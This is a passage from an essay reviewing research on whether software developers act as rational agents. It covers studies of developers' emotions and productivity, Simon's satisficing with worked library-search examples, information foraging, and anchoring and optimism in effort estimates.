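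κ = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so these raters barely agree about anger, despite the 92%.

Graziotin reports that Murgia's raters agreed only on love, joy and sadness, and that the researchers advised toolmakers to concentrate on those three. The researchers also tested whether showing raters the earlier comments in a discussion helped. Graziotin writes that agreement improved, though not significantly, whereas the original paper reports that it fell slightly. Raters who knew more about a discussion apparently became less sure what the commenters felt.

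Other studies that Graziotin reviews suggest caution about reading emotions from text. Jurado and Rodriguez (2015) analysed issues from nine well-known GitHub projects and found that over 80% of the content of each project had no strong emotional tone. Tourani and colleagues (2014) tested an automatic tool for detecting emotion on the mailing lists of two Apache projects. Human raters confirmed about 30% of its verdicts in months with a positive tone and 13% in months with a negative one, although its makers advertised a precision of more than 60%. The tool often found emotion in neutral emails.

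Murgia's study shows that developers express some emotions clearly enough for others to recognise them, but it does not show that they choose inconsistently. For example, a developer who thanks a stranger for a patch may be sincerely grateful and also hope for another one.

### Happier students and a planning puzzle

Graziotin's own experiments dealt with a different question, whether developers who feel better also perform better. In January 2012 he and his colleagues tested 42 computer science students at the Free University of Bozen-Bolzano in Italy. The students first filled in a questionnaire that scored the balance of their positive and negative feelings from −24 to +24. They then wrote captions for two ambiguous photographs, as if for a contest, and five judges with a background in design, the humanities or creative writing rated each caption's creativity.

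After filling in the questionnaire again, the students played the Tower of London, a puzzle about planning how to move disks between piles to reach a given pattern. It has 12 problems, with up to three attempts at each. The researchers considered it similar to designing an algorithm, with the advantage of not depending on any programming language. Each student's score was the points earned divided by the time spent planning before the first move, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

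The researchers first looked for a relationship between the feelings balance and the scores across all students, and found nothing significant. They then split the students at the median balance into a less happy and a happier group, with these average results:

| | Less happy group | Happier group |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity of all captions (1 to 7) | 3.13 | 3.08 |
| Creativity of best caption (1 to 7) | 4.02 | 3.98 |
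| Number of captions | 4.70 | 5.90 |
| Puzzle score (0 to 1) | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Only the difference in the puzzle score was statistically significant (p = 0.008). It was also large, at about 0.9 standard deviations.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Splitting the students at the median throws away information. The median before the puzzle was 10, so a student with a balance of 9 was grouped with one at −5 rather than one at 11. Graziotin defends the split by arguing that no known regression method gave valid results and that similar research uses it. But trying a second analysis after the first finds nothing raises the chance of a false positive. The result survives a correction for the four comparisons in the table (4 × 0.008 = 0.032), but that correction does not cover the earlier regressions.

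The scoring is another problem, because a student who earns half the points in half the planning time gets the same score as one who earns all of them in the full time. The happier students may have been quicker to start without being better at solving the problems. Haste could be a disadvantage in programming, where a hurried design may take longer to repair than it took to write.

Almost nobody in the experiment was very unhappy. The average balance was 7.6 at the start and 8.7 before the puzzle, and no student scored below −9, so the study provides little evidence about very unhappy developers. Nor does it show what caused the difference, because the researchers measured the students' feelings without changing them. Students who plan well may be happier because their studies are going well. Graziotin argues against inducing moods because the usual methods, such as showing people a film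 clip, have small effects, and making people unhappy for weeks would be unethical. He mentions the 2014 outcry over an experiment in which Facebook made some 700,000 users' feeds more positive or more negative for a week.

Earlier psychological research did not clearly predict the result. Some studies had found that negative moods encourage careful, analytical thinking, and in a 1995 study, people in a good mood did worse on logic problems. A single experiment with 42 students can't settle how mood affects analytical thinking.

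### Eight developers at their own desks

In a second study, Graziotin and his colleagues watched four students and four professionals work on their own software projects for 90 minutes each. Every ten minutes, the developers used a set of pictures to rate how pleasant, alert and in control of the task they felt. They also rated their productivity. The researchers measured each rating against that person's average, so the analysis compared each developer's better moments with their worse ones.

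In 72 sets of ratings, developers rated themselves as more productive when they felt better and more in control, while alertness made no significant difference. The statistical model accounted for about 38% of the variation in the productivity ratings, with control contributing 22 percentage points and pleasantness 14. The size of pleasantness's effect is unclear because its estimated coefficient was only 0.04, compared with 0.55 for control, in a model that also allowed both to change over time.

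The developers rated both their feelings and their productivity themselves, and the two overlap. A developer who has just found a bug is likely to feel pleased, in control and productive at once. In interviews afterwards, none of the eight could explain exactly how they had defined productivity, though six said it had to do with what they expected to achieve by the end of the session. Six also denied that their feelings had influenced their performance, which may mean that they were unaware of the influence or that their progress had influenced their mood instead.

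Müller and Fritz (2015) built on this work and found some support for the second explanation. They studied 17 participants, six professional developers and 11 doctoral students, who made changes to programs while wearing sensors. As in Graziotin's work, participants' feelings were correlated with the progress they thought they were making. Finding and understanding the relevant code went with positive emotions, and unclear goals and distractions with negative ones. But Müller and Fritz also relied on participants' own judgement of their progress, so the study does not show that happier developers write better software or more of it.

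Experiments that tried to change developers' moods have had mixed results. Khan and colleagues (2010) induced moods and then tested debugging. An alert mood went with better performance, but a pleasant mood alone did not, which is almost the reverse of what Graziotin found. Lesiuk (2005) followed 56 software engineers at four companies for five weeks and took away their music in the fourth. Their mood and self-rated performance were lowest that week, but the correlation was not statistically significant.

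An economist could accept the claim that happiness makes developers more productive without changing the model of the rational agent. Graziotin begins with the perks that companies such as Google provide to keep developers happy and, supposedly, productive. For a developer who costs 150,000 dollars a year and is worth that much, a profit-maximising company would spend 3,000 dollars on perks if they raised output by more than 2%. A link between happiness and productivity would matter more to Simon, who objected that people have limited ability to calculate. If moods affect that ability, the same developer may be able to compare six designs on a good day and only two on a bad one.

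### Friedman's defence of false assumptions

The argument also needs the premise that theories with false assumptions mislead. The economist Milton Friedman rejected this in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts what it is meant to explain, and not separately by how realistic its assumptions are. He gave the example of an expert billiard player, whose shots we can predict well by assuming that the player works out the angles with complicated formulas, although no player does this.

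He added that the assumption of rationality might predict well in business because firms that do not act as if they were maximising profits tend to lose money and disappear, whatever their managers are thinking. This argument is weaker for individual developers, who rarely lose a job over a poor module design and may have moved to another team by the time the consequences appear.

Judged by their predictions, as Friedman proposed, some rational models of software work do better than others. Lerner and Tirole's theory of career concerns fits the higher wages of high-ranking Apache contributors, even if few of them calculated the gain in advance. The model of testers who exaggerate the priority of their bugs predicts far more exaggeration than engineers report, so Friedman's defence does not justify it.

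The test itself also has a problem. The philosopher Daniel Hausman compared relying on it to buying a used car after a road test without looking under the bonnet. The drive shows how the car runs today, but the engine's condition helps predict how it will run on roads the buyer has not tried. Likewise, a false assumption may do no harm in the cases a researcher has checked but cause errors in others.

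Suppose a developer values 5 days saved now the same as 6 days saved in a year. A model with a constant discount rate of 20% a year fits this choice exactly, and it implies that the developer would want 5 × 1.2⁵ = 12.4 days in return for waiting five years. But if the developer's rate falls with the delay, to 10% a year over five years, 5 × 1.1⁵ = 8.1 days would be enough. A manager who relied on the model would then wrongly expect the developer to refuse a clean-up that takes 5 days now and saves 10 in five years.

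Friedman was defending predictions, so his argument has little bearing on the many rational methods in software engineering that only give advice, such as calculating how much a company should pay for a prototype.

### Whether "fallacy" is the right word

A fallacy is an error in reasoning, so assuming that developers are rational agents is not in itself a fallacy, even if the assumption is false. It may not even be a mistake if a researcher knowingly adopts it as a simplification. The normative fallacy, inferring people's actual reasons from a model of what they should do, is a better candidate for the term. Suppose that, according to a formula, a team should clean up a module, but the team leaves it alone. A researcher commits the fallacy by concluding that the team must have expected to retire the module soon, since the team may never have considered a clean-up.

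The charge rests on a doubtful inference that because few papers are about people, the field must share a belief that people are rational. "Neglect" is a more accurate word for what Graziotin and Lenberg and colleagues found. Before Graziotin began his research, he could find only two published studies that used psychological tests to relate developers' affect to their performance, which is very few for a field that depends so heavily on concentration and problem solving.

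This does not mean researchers should give up the assumption of rationality altogether. Where it is false and leads to bad predictions, they need to replace it with another theory of choice, as behavioural economists did with prospect theory. Graziotin's work relates how developers feel to how well they work, but it is not a theory of choice because it does not predict, for example, whether they will pick a tool with predictable results or a riskier one. It could be added to such a theory, for example to explain why someone considers fewer options when tired or upset. Murgia's milder claim that the rational view is incomplete fits this supplementary role better than the charge that the view is a fallacy.

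## Bounded rationality and satisficing

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) set out the best-known replacement for the rational agent. He saw a "complete lack of evidence" that people facing choices of any complexity do the calculations economic theory requires, and he wanted a theory that fits the information and computing ability they actually have.

Simon introduced the word "satisfice", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", in 1956 and the phrase "bounded rationality" in a 1957 book. He later applied the phrase to any theory that includes limits on a person's capacity to process information. Some of these limits are internal, such as a developer's slow memory, which restricts what they can do just as a slow network does.

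### Aspiration levels

Simon's main simplification was to sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones. Someone selling a house may decide that 15,000 dollars is acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it. Psychologists call this boundary an aspiration level. Any sensible seller would prefer 25,000 dollars to 16,000, though both are satisfactory, but Simon argued that the seller may never have the two offers at once and often has to accept or refuse one before seeing the next.

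He used two chess positions to test how much work this saves. Eight further moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. He needed to examine fewer than 100 of them because he looked for a move that led to a clearly won position rather than the best move.

Aspiration levels rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. Simon called this a "vague principle", but it explains why a search usually ends. A developer whose first three date libraries all pass the tests may start to insist on good documentation as well. One who has rejected ten may stop requiring support for old browsers. A more persistent developer would keep the standard and search more widely, for example among libraries in another language.

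The same idea works for several criteria that have no common scale. Simon's example is a choice between jobs that differ in salary, climate and prestige. The chooser sets a minimum for each and accepts a job that meets them all. If the team that scored three frameworks earlier on speed, documentation and licence sets a minimum of 5 out of 10 for each, only framework A passes, with scores of 5, 5 and 9, even though it ranked last on the weighted total. The team doesn't have to choose weights, but it must reject framework B, which is much faster, because its documentation scored 4.

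People also look for options that nobody offered them. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to calculate the odds. Many rejected the listed options and tried to invent safer ones. This was not a controlled experiment, and Simon called it "crude empiricism", but it supports the complaint of Fagerholm and colleagues that scoring methods begin only after someone has found the options.

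### Choosing a library

Suppose a developer needs a library for reading PDF files and has many to choose from. Their quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the effort of trying one out is equivalent to losing 0.02 of quality. The developer tries them one at a time and stops at the first that meets a threshold.

With a threshold of 0.8, one library in five is good enough, so the search takes five trials on average and costs 0.10. The libraries that pass have an average quality of 0.90, which leaves a net value of 0.80. For any threshold *t*, the calculation is

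net value = (1 + t)/2 − 0.02/(1 − t)

| Rule | Average number of trials | Average quality | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first library | 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Stop at 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Stop at 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Stop at 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Stop at 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Test 20 and keep the best | 20 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The best threshold is 0.8. If a developer has found a library of exactly that quality, the next one has a one in five chance of being better and, if it is better, the average improvement is 0.1. The expected gain from another trial is therefore 0.02, which equals the cost of the trial.

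A rough guess at the threshold does almost as well, since any value from 0.7 to 0.87 comes within 0.02 of the best result. Testing 20 libraries finds a very good one, but the effort of testing leaves the developer only slightly better off than taking the first library on the list.

The example assumes that the developer knows how quality is distributed and what a trial costs, that every trial costs the same, and that a trial reveals a library's exact quality. It also treats quality as a single number and considers only the average result. In practice, the first search results are probably better than the fiftieth, and some faults only show up after months of use.

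Simon would not have called computing the 0.8 satisficing. In an appendix to the 1955 paper, he solved the same problem for the house seller. The best price to hold out for on a given day equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offers and continuing optimally, just as the threshold of 0.8 equals the net value of a fresh search. Using this price only takes comparing each offer with a number, but calculating it requires nearly complete information about future offers. Someone who does that calculation is maximising expected value with the cost of searching included. Simon's own seller starts with a high price, watches what offers come in, and adjusts the price without calculating any probabilities.

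Suppose the developer does something similar, starting with a standard of 0.9, lowering it by 0.1 after each failure and never going back to a rejected library. This gives a net value of 0.74, which is 0.06 less than the developer would get by knowing the best threshold. Now suppose that, unknown to the developer, no PDF library is better than 0.6. A developer who sticks to the 0.8 threshold will search forever. The developer with the falling standard stops after about seven trials, with a net value of 0.33. A developer who knew the true range could have got 0.45.

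In *Satisficing*, the economist Roy Radner confirms that a fixed aspiration level is the best rule when the distribution is known and each trial costs the same. He adds that in some fairly simple and plausible search problems, no aspiration level is optimal, not even one that changes with what the searcher has found so far. He thinks theorists of bounded rationality should start from the observation that people commonly satisfice even in complicated problems, and work out the consequences.

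Simon later used "satisfice" more broadly. In his Nobel lecture, quoted in *AHA! Strategies for Gaining Insights into Software Design* (2024), he said that people can satisfice either by finding the best solution for a simplified world or by "finding satisfactory solutions for a more realistic world". On this view, a developer who treats 0.8 as the best value for a world where quality is evenly spread is satisficing, and so is one who knows the even spread is a fiction but uses 0.8 because it is probably good enough for real libraries.

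Satisficing is hard to recognise from choices alone. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) describes an experiment in which people chose one sum from a list and won a prize equal to its answer. The sums were easy but took effort, and most people stopped when they reached a high enough prize, without working out all of them. A satisficer would do this, but so would someone who had calculated the best threshold for stopping. An experimenter could tell the two apart by making the sums harder or changing the spread of prizes, then checking whether people's thresholds moved by the amount the calculation requires.

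Without such tests, "satisficing" can become meaningless, because whatever a person settles for was presumably satisfactory to them. When options arrive in a fixed order, as offers for a house do, the theory predicts that the seller takes the first satisfactory one. Simon acknowledged that it makes no such prediction for chess, because nobody has a theory of the order in which players consider moves. Developers who find libraries through a search engine are more like the house seller, since they probably work down the list.

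The result also depends on the environment a person searches. A search takes five trials on average if one library in five meets the threshold, but a hundred if only one in a hundred does. Simon argued in his 1956 paper that people and animals can manage with simple ways of choosing partly because their environments make such methods work. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer later developed this idea in research on heuristics.

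### Judging the procedure

Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) distinguishes two standards of rationality. A choice is substantively rational if it suits the person's goals in the circumstances. If the goal is the cheapest diet that meets certain nutritional requirements, there is one right answer, which depends only on the prices and nutritional content of the foods, however the person arrives at it. Behaviour is procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. Programmers draw a similar distinction between the correct output of a function and a good algorithm for computing it.

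The procedural standard matters most when nobody can find the best answer in a reasonable time. Simon's example was the travelling salesman who wants the shortest route through many cities. A computer could in principle find it by checking every route, but the number of routes soon becomes too large as cities are added. Advice to "take the shortest route" is then useless, and Simon thought a theory of rational choice for such problems should identify efficient methods for finding good routes. He therefore meant his theory to be normative as well as descriptive, since one method can be better than another for a person with limited time even if neither finds the best answer.

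Bounded rationality is different from irrationality. A developer who stops after evaluating four libraries because the release is due may have acted sensibly, even if the fifth was better. A developer who requires a licence that allows commercial use but knowingly installs a library whose licence forbids it has failed by their own standard. A limited procedure can still be a bad one. Taking the first search result may be fine for a weekend project but reckless for software that controls an insulin pump.

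Some cases are harder to classify. Simon describes experiments in which people predict the next symbol in a random sequence, where 70% are X and 30% are O, and earn a reward for each correct guess. Always guessing X is right 70% of the time. Most people instead guess X about 70% of the time and O about 30%, so they are right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. They act as if the sequence had a pattern they could find, which is a mistake when the sequence is random. But a developer who looks for a pattern in a test that fails on three builds out of ten is often right to, since the failures may coincide with a nightly backup, for example.

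Bounded rationality covers limits on what people can work out as well as on what they know. Chess players can see the whole board and know all the rules, yet they cannot work out the best move. Similarly, a team planning a release that somehow knew the value and cost of every combination of 40 possible features would still have more than a trillion combinations to compare. More information would not help this team, but it would help a developer who does not know whether a library is secure.

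Bounded rationality can be reinterpreted as ordinary maximising in which the developer counts thinking time as a cost and stops when further thought is no longer worth it. Simon accepted that satisficing can be described formally in this way, but objected that people generally do not know these costs, and that the interesting problem then becomes how to devise a workable procedure. The reinterpretation also leads to a regress, because working out how long to think about a design takes thought, and so does working out how long to spend on that. Radner makes a similar point about search strategies, which people can try to improve in turn. He argues that at some level it is no longer useful to assume that they do so optimally.

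Radner also shows how to evaluate a simple procedure without assuming that anyone optimises. In his model, a manager looks after several activities and always works on whichever is in the worst state, which Radner calls "putting out fires". Suppose a team runs three services. On average, each improves by 5 points a week while the team works on it and declines by 2 while the team neglects it. If the team puts out fires, each service ends up with a third of the team's time and gains 5 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 1/3 of a point a week. With a fourth service, each gets a quarter of the time and loses 1/4 of a point a week, so sooner or later one will fall below an acceptable level.

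In Radner's model, if putting out fires gives no chance of keeping every activity above the survival level indefinitely, no other way of dividing the effort does either. A team with four services in this position cannot solve the problem by planning and needs more people or fewer services. When survival is possible, another rule might give a better chance of it, but firefighting requires the manager to know only which service is doing worst.

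Replacing the rational agent with a satisficer would not answer every critic of research on software design. The "Rational Paradigm" that Ralph criticises already includes satisficing. In the view he describes, designers try to optimise a design for known goals and constraints, and settle for a good enough one when the problem is too large. He objects to the assumption that the goals and constraints are known, and this objection applies equally to a designer who searches for the best solution and one who accepts the first adequate one.

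### How software designers decide

*Four presumed gaps in the software engineering research community's knowledge* (Prechelt, 2019) suggests that researchers' understanding of what makes software good enough is underdeveloped. It reports on 54 interviews, all but one with senior researchers, mostly held at a large conference in 2018. Prechelt handed interviewees a card stating that software is complex, that most systems work only approximately well and that most engineers have modest abilities, then asked what keeps the software world from breaking down. He inferred gaps like this one largely from what people failed to mention. That is weak evidence because half of the interviews lasted between four and ten minutes, but the respondents were experts and he had asked them about exactly this kind of puzzle.

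Zannier, Chiasson and Maurer (2007) interviewed 25 software designers for *A model of design decision making based on empirical results of interviews*. They looked for signs of rational decision making, in which a designer compares options, and of naturalistic decision making, which the psychologist Gary Klein found among experienced people who recognise a situation and act on it. They found both, and the structure of the design problem determined which aspects of each the designers used. The more structured the decision, the fewer options they considered.

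This is surprising if one expects people to compare options when a problem is clear and improvise when it is vague. It also seems to conflict with Zannier and Maurer's interviews, in which, according to the review by Becker and colleagues, designers compared options mainly when the problem was well defined. The two findings may concern different things. A designer adding a login page to an online shop has a clear problem and has probably built several login pages, so one design comes to mind and the designer goes ahead with it. If the company's security rules have narrowed the choice to two methods, the same designer may compare them carefully. Interviews can't settle this, because people may describe their decisions as more orderly than they were.

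A designer who considers only one option may be satisficing, accepting the first design because it is good enough, or may know from experience that it is the best. To study when people stop looking for options, researchers need a task in which participants could have continued.

Tang and van Vliet (2015), in *Software Designers Satisfice*, gave participants six short descriptions of software systems, each with a debatable conclusion. The participants were 32 second-year computer science students in Amsterdam and 40 professionals with an average of 16 years' experience. In one description, the conclusion was that Pakistan could viably replace cash tickets on all its public transport within 18 months with a smart card that travellers could buy for $4.50 and top up at banks and cash machines. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 7 and wrote down their reasons, with no time limit.

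The researchers wrote the conclusions to be open to many objections, and counted 51 different ones across the six descriptions. The average student gave 6.6 of them and the average professional 7.6, a difference that was not statistically significant. For the smart card, 13 professionals and 6 students questioned whether people in a poor country could afford it, and 15 professionals and 11 students pointed out that many have no access to banks or cash machines. Most participants found only one or two of the 12 possible objections. They spent about four or five minutes on each description.

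In a second round, 11 of the professionals explained how they had worked. They had wanted to be thorough but to finish quickly. Some stopped once they had found what they considered the main reasons, and one said, "when I saw a red flag, that was enough for me to disagree". Several thought they would have disagreed more strongly if they had kept looking. These comments are the study's best evidence of satisficing because they describe a stopping rule as well as a small number of reasons.

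The share of reasons that people found is much less informative. Tang and van Vliet compiled their list of 51, which they called the "normative set", from the participants' own answers. If another hundred people had taken part, the list would probably have grown and everyone's percentage fallen, without anyone reasoning worse. A good decision also doesn't require every possible reason. If travellers can't afford the card, the scheme is not viable, and finding eleven more objections will not change that. The result for the simplest description is more informative, because the list had only two objections to it and the average professional found 0.8 of them.

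Because the researchers had planted objections, more thought would mostly have made participants more negative. On a real project, further thought may turn up reasons on both sides and leave the decision unchanged. Real designers can also ask questions and, unlike the participants, they bear the consequences of a bad decision. Four minutes may have been enough for an imaginary ticketing system. Tang and van Vliet acknowledge that participants may not have wanted to spend long on the exercise, but note that many professionals said they stopped because they had enough reasons, and none said they had run out of time.

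Four professionals behaved differently. They found about twice as many reasons as the others, held firmer opinions, and spent between 5 and 7.5 minutes on each description, while other professionals spent around 4. Tang and van Vliet call them "non-satisficing" and report that the difference in the number of reasons was statistically significant. But the test adds little, because the four were picked out for giving so many reasons. The study also reports that they seldom argued by analogy, for example from London's travel card to Pakistan's, but their average of 0.5 analogies each (two among four people) was close to the other professionals' average of about 0.6.

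The four may also have been satisficing with a higher standard, since they stopped too and nobody came close to finding all 51 reasons. In Simon's terms, a firm that wants more careful designs would try to raise the aspiration level, perhaps by asking designers for three objections before they approve a design. Tang and van Vliet suggest that designers should learn to recognise when they are settling too early, especially on complex and unfamiliar problems, but they did not test whether this improves designs.

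### Searching through code

Programmers face a similar stopping problem when they look for the cause of a bug, because they must decide which code to read next and when to give up on it. Information foraging theory, which Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card developed in the 1990s, describes this search as a hunt. It was first used to explain how people browse the web, and according to *Improving Recommender Systems Beyond the Algorithm* (2018), it grew out of biologists' theory of how animals find food. The information a person wants is the prey, and it lies in linked "patches", which in a program might be files or methods. People choose a link by its "scent", the cues that suggest what lies behind it, such as the name of a method.

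*Find Unique Usages* (2020) summarises how the theory applies to developers, who try to get as much valuable information as they can for as little navigation as possible. Suppose that dates on invoices are wrong. A developer sees a 60% chance that the fault is in a long method called parseDate, which takes 3 minutes to read, and a 30% chance that it is in a short one called formatDate, which takes 1 minute. The expected value per minute is 0.6/3 = 0.2 for parseDate and 0.3/1 = 0.3 for formatDate, so the theory predicts that the developer will start with formatDate, although the fault is more likely to be in parseDate. This order is also quicker on average. If the developer reads the second method only when the fault is not in the first, it takes 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.1 minutes, compared with 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 minutes for the other order.

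The theory also predicts that better tools will change where people look. If an editor could summarise parseDate so that it took one minute to check, the developer should start there. When to leave a patch depends on what the developer could be finding elsewhere. Someone who has learned nothing new from a file in five minutes should move on if another file looks more promising, even if the first still has unread code.

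Foraging theory allows for limits of time and knowledge: a developer can't read everything and has only names and other cues to go by. It departs less from economics than Simon's theory does, because the developer still tries to maximise information per unit of effort, using estimates of both. This is similar to the calculation that gave the threshold of 0.8 for libraries. Foraging theory would be closer to Simon's if developers followed any link that seemed good enough, without comparing the links.

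Developers' estimates are often too optimistic. *Find Unique Usages* cites a finding that half of their navigation choices gave them less value than they had expected. Someone whose guesses were too high as often as too low would also be disappointed about half of the time, so this finding alone doesn't show poor judgement. A developer who always follows the most promising link would normally be disappointed even more often, because a link can look the most promising only because the developer has overestimated it. To find out whether developers search badly, researchers would also have to check what developers would have found behind the links they passed over.

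## Anchoring and optimism in estimates of effort

Estimates of effort are easier to check than searches through code. A developer who predicts that a feature will take 40 hours can compare that prediction with the time it actually took to build. Researchers can also ask two groups to estimate the work for the same specification, after showing one group an irrelevant number. If developers judge well, the two groups should give the same estimate on average.

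Anchoring, psychologists' term for the pull of a previously seen number on a later estimate, often affects estimates of software effort. *Anchoring and Adjustment in Software Estimation* (Aranda, 2005), a master's thesis, reports an early experiment on this effect, whose results Aranda also published with his supervisor, Steve Easterbrook. He gave 23 people, 18 computer science graduate students and five software professionals, a ten-page description of a program for analysing foreign trade statistics. They worked alone with any method they liked, typically for about an hour and a half, and estimated how many months the project would take.

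Aranda varied only a comment by a middle manager at the client. One group read that the manager had no experience with software projects but guessed "about 2 months", and another read the same comment with 20 months. In both versions the manager added that the guess might be wrong and that the client would wait for a better estimate. A control group read only that the manager had no experience of estimating.

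| Manager's guess | Participants | Average estimate, everyone | Average estimate, people who had estimated real projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 9 | 6.8 months | 7.8 months |
| None | 6 | 8.3 months | 9.0 months |
| 20 months | 8 | 17.4 months | 17.8 months |

The high guess made a statistically significant difference. The low one did not, perhaps because the groups were small or because people given no guess were already optimistic. The high guess influenced experienced people too. Nobody built the program, so the experiment can't show which group's estimates were closest, but a remark by someone who knows nothing about software doesn't change how long the work takes, so it is no reason to raise an estimate from 8 months to 17.

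A rational agent might still give the remark some weight, since a client may know things that the documents leave out. If people working from the documents alone would estimate 8.3 months, as the control group did, then those who read the high guess moved 78% of the way from there to 20 months. Someone combining two independent estimates should give more weight to the one with smaller errors, so a weight of 78% would be right only if the manager's errors were about half the size of the estimator's own. That is hard to believe of someone who admits to being a novice. The weight for the low guess was 24%, which is easier to defend. Both figures are rough because the control group had only six people.

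Even absurd numbers can influence estimates of effort. Science Norway's *This makes us miss the mark in completion time* describes experiments by the psychologist Erik Løhre with 381 professional developers. In one, developers who first had to say whether a searchable library system would take less than 10 hours then estimated about 30 hours, compared with 60 for a control group. In another, developers had to say whether an application for displaying information on maps would take less than 1,000 hours. Nearly all agreed that it would, and they then estimated 160 hours on average, compared with 40 for the control group.

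*Numerical anchors and their strong effects on software development effort estimates* (Løhre and Jørgensen, 2016) also examined whether the precision of the anchor or the credibility of its source matters. It found strong anchoring but no clear evidence that either factor changed the size of the effect. This counts against the idea that developers were sensibly learning from the number, because a more credible source should then have influenced them more. But a developer might also take the question itself as a hint, since people rarely ask whether a job will take less than 1,000 hours unless it could be a big one.

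### Why a number might pull an estimate

According to the insufficient adjustment model, which goes back to Tversky and Kahneman in 1974, people start from the anchor, move away from it step by step, and stop as soon as they reach a plausible value. A developer who finds anything from 5 to 15 months plausible for a project would stop at 5 when starting from 2 months and at 15 when starting from 20. This is satisficing applied to numbers, and it biases the estimate because the developer always stops at the edge of the plausible range nearest the anchor.

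The selective accessibility model instead explains anchoring by the information an anchor brings to mind. A developer considering whether a project might take 20 months thinks of reasons it could, such as an awkward data format or a slow client. Those reasons are still fresh when the developer makes the estimate, and they push it up. An anchor of 2 months would bring to mind reasons the project could be quick, such as libraries that already do half the work, and push the estimate down.

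Neither model has done well in recent tests. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, regard the selective accessibility model as already refuted. They tested one implication of the adjustment model, that people with less time to adjust should end up closer to the anchor, and found no such effect in four studies with 898 participants in total.

In the first study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after being given a hint, such as that the river was shorter than a certain length. Estimates with high anchors exceeded those with low anchors by 1,567 kilometres on average, but a two-minute limit did not significantly widen the gap. People with the limit answered in about half the time but did not report feeling more hurried, so the limit may have put too little pressure on them. The hints were also true, so people who know little about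 rivers are right to use them. The study is therefore better evidence about the effect of time than about how irrational anchoring is.

In software, an anchor can also change what people think they are estimating. Shape of Code's *Estimation experiments* (2022) describes a default estimate of a couple of hours for almost any task at a hackathon, where the plan is to find a library and write some code to connect it. The same feature for a bank could take weeks. A client who mentions 10 hours may want something like the hackathon version, and a developer who lowers the estimate may have understood the client correctly.

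### Customers' expectations and paid work

In a 2004 study by Jørgensen and Dag Sjøberg, customers' expectations influenced estimates even when the researchers said that the expectations were no guide to the effort required. The estimators thought that the influence was small or absent. If developers used a client's number only as a clue to what the client wants, they should stop using it when told that it means nothing. Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, cite this among several studies in which people could not ignore a number on request. They accept that following a number can be sensible, for example when it comes from a competent project leader.

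In experiments with 410 developers, each saw either a low or a high figure for productivity before estimating the productivity of their own projects. The two groups' average estimates differed by 1.19 standard deviations. If the estimates followed a bell curve, the average developer who saw the high figure would have given a higher estimate than 88% of those who saw the low one. A workshop about biases reduced the effect but did not remove it.

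Anchored estimates could also come from a wish to please. Aranda tried to rule this out by having participants read the manager's comment rather than hear it, and by giving them nothing to gain from agreeing. Jørgensen and Grimstad studied the question with 374 hired developers (summarised by the research-review website It Will Never Work in Theory, 2012). They found bias among developers from all the countries they studied, with no strong or systematic differences between regions. The bias was stronger in people who put more emphasis on their relationships with others. Such people may look harder for hidden messages in what a client says, or care more about giving a welcome answer, so part of their "error" could be politeness or good business.

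Most of these studies took place under artificial conditions, and the effects were much smaller when companies were paid to estimate. *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates* (Aranda, 2011) reviews an experiment in which Jørgensen and Grimstad paid 46 outsourcing companies to estimate the same five projects. Some companies received the original specification. For the others, the researchers shortened the text without removing content, mentioned how little effort the old system had taken, mentioned that the client expected a low cost, or set a short period for the work. The effects mostly went in the expected direction but were often not statistically significant.

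Two of those changes may be relevant to the estimate. The effort that went into an old system is a reasonable clue to the effort of replacing it, and a short schedule can force a company to add people who then need coordinating. Even a rational estimator might have responded to these changes, which makes the small effects more surprising. Shepperd and colleagues' results suggest that the companies' resistance to anchors does not come from being professionals. Paid estimators may read the specification more carefully, or the anchors may have had less effect as single sentences in a longer document. The field experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

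### The planning fallacy and ranges that are too narrow

An anchor can push an estimate up or down, but in practice estimates are usually too low. Moløkken and Jørgensen's 2003 review found that, on average, software projects took 30% to 40% more effort than estimated. One explanation is the planning fallacy, Kahneman and Tversky's name for the tendency to expect one's own task to go smoothly while knowing that similar tasks have run late. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students how long they would take to finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56.

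The mistake is to plan from the details of the task and ignore how long similar tasks have taken. Suppose a team's last ten features took 13 days on average, after estimates of 10. A rational estimator who arrives at 10 days for the next feature should say 13, unless there is reason to think this one is different. The planner instead recalls why each earlier feature ran late and concludes that none of those things will happen again. That may be true, but something else will probably delay the new feature.

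Developers also overrate their accuracy. A 90% range should include the actual effort nine times out of ten, but Jørgensen has found that software professionals' 90% ranges do so only about 60% to 70% of the time. In Aranda's experiment, participants thought their estimates might be off by 26% on average, although the estimates ran from 3 months to 28. No single duration fell within more than 39% of their ranges, so at least 61% of participants would have been wrong however long the project had taken. The anchors caused some of that disagreement, but even in the control group at least half would have been wrong.

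Narrow ranges may benefit the developers who give them. In *The Use of Precision of Software Development Effort Estimates to Communicate Uncertainty*, Jørgensen found that software professionals took an inaccurate estimate with too many digits, such as 975 hours rather than 1,000, as a sign of incompetence. But a range that was too narrow made the developer look more competent, even when the actual effort fell outside it. A developer who knows this has an incentive to sound surer than the evidence allows, and training people to judge uncertainty better would not remove it.

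### Overruns without optimistic developers

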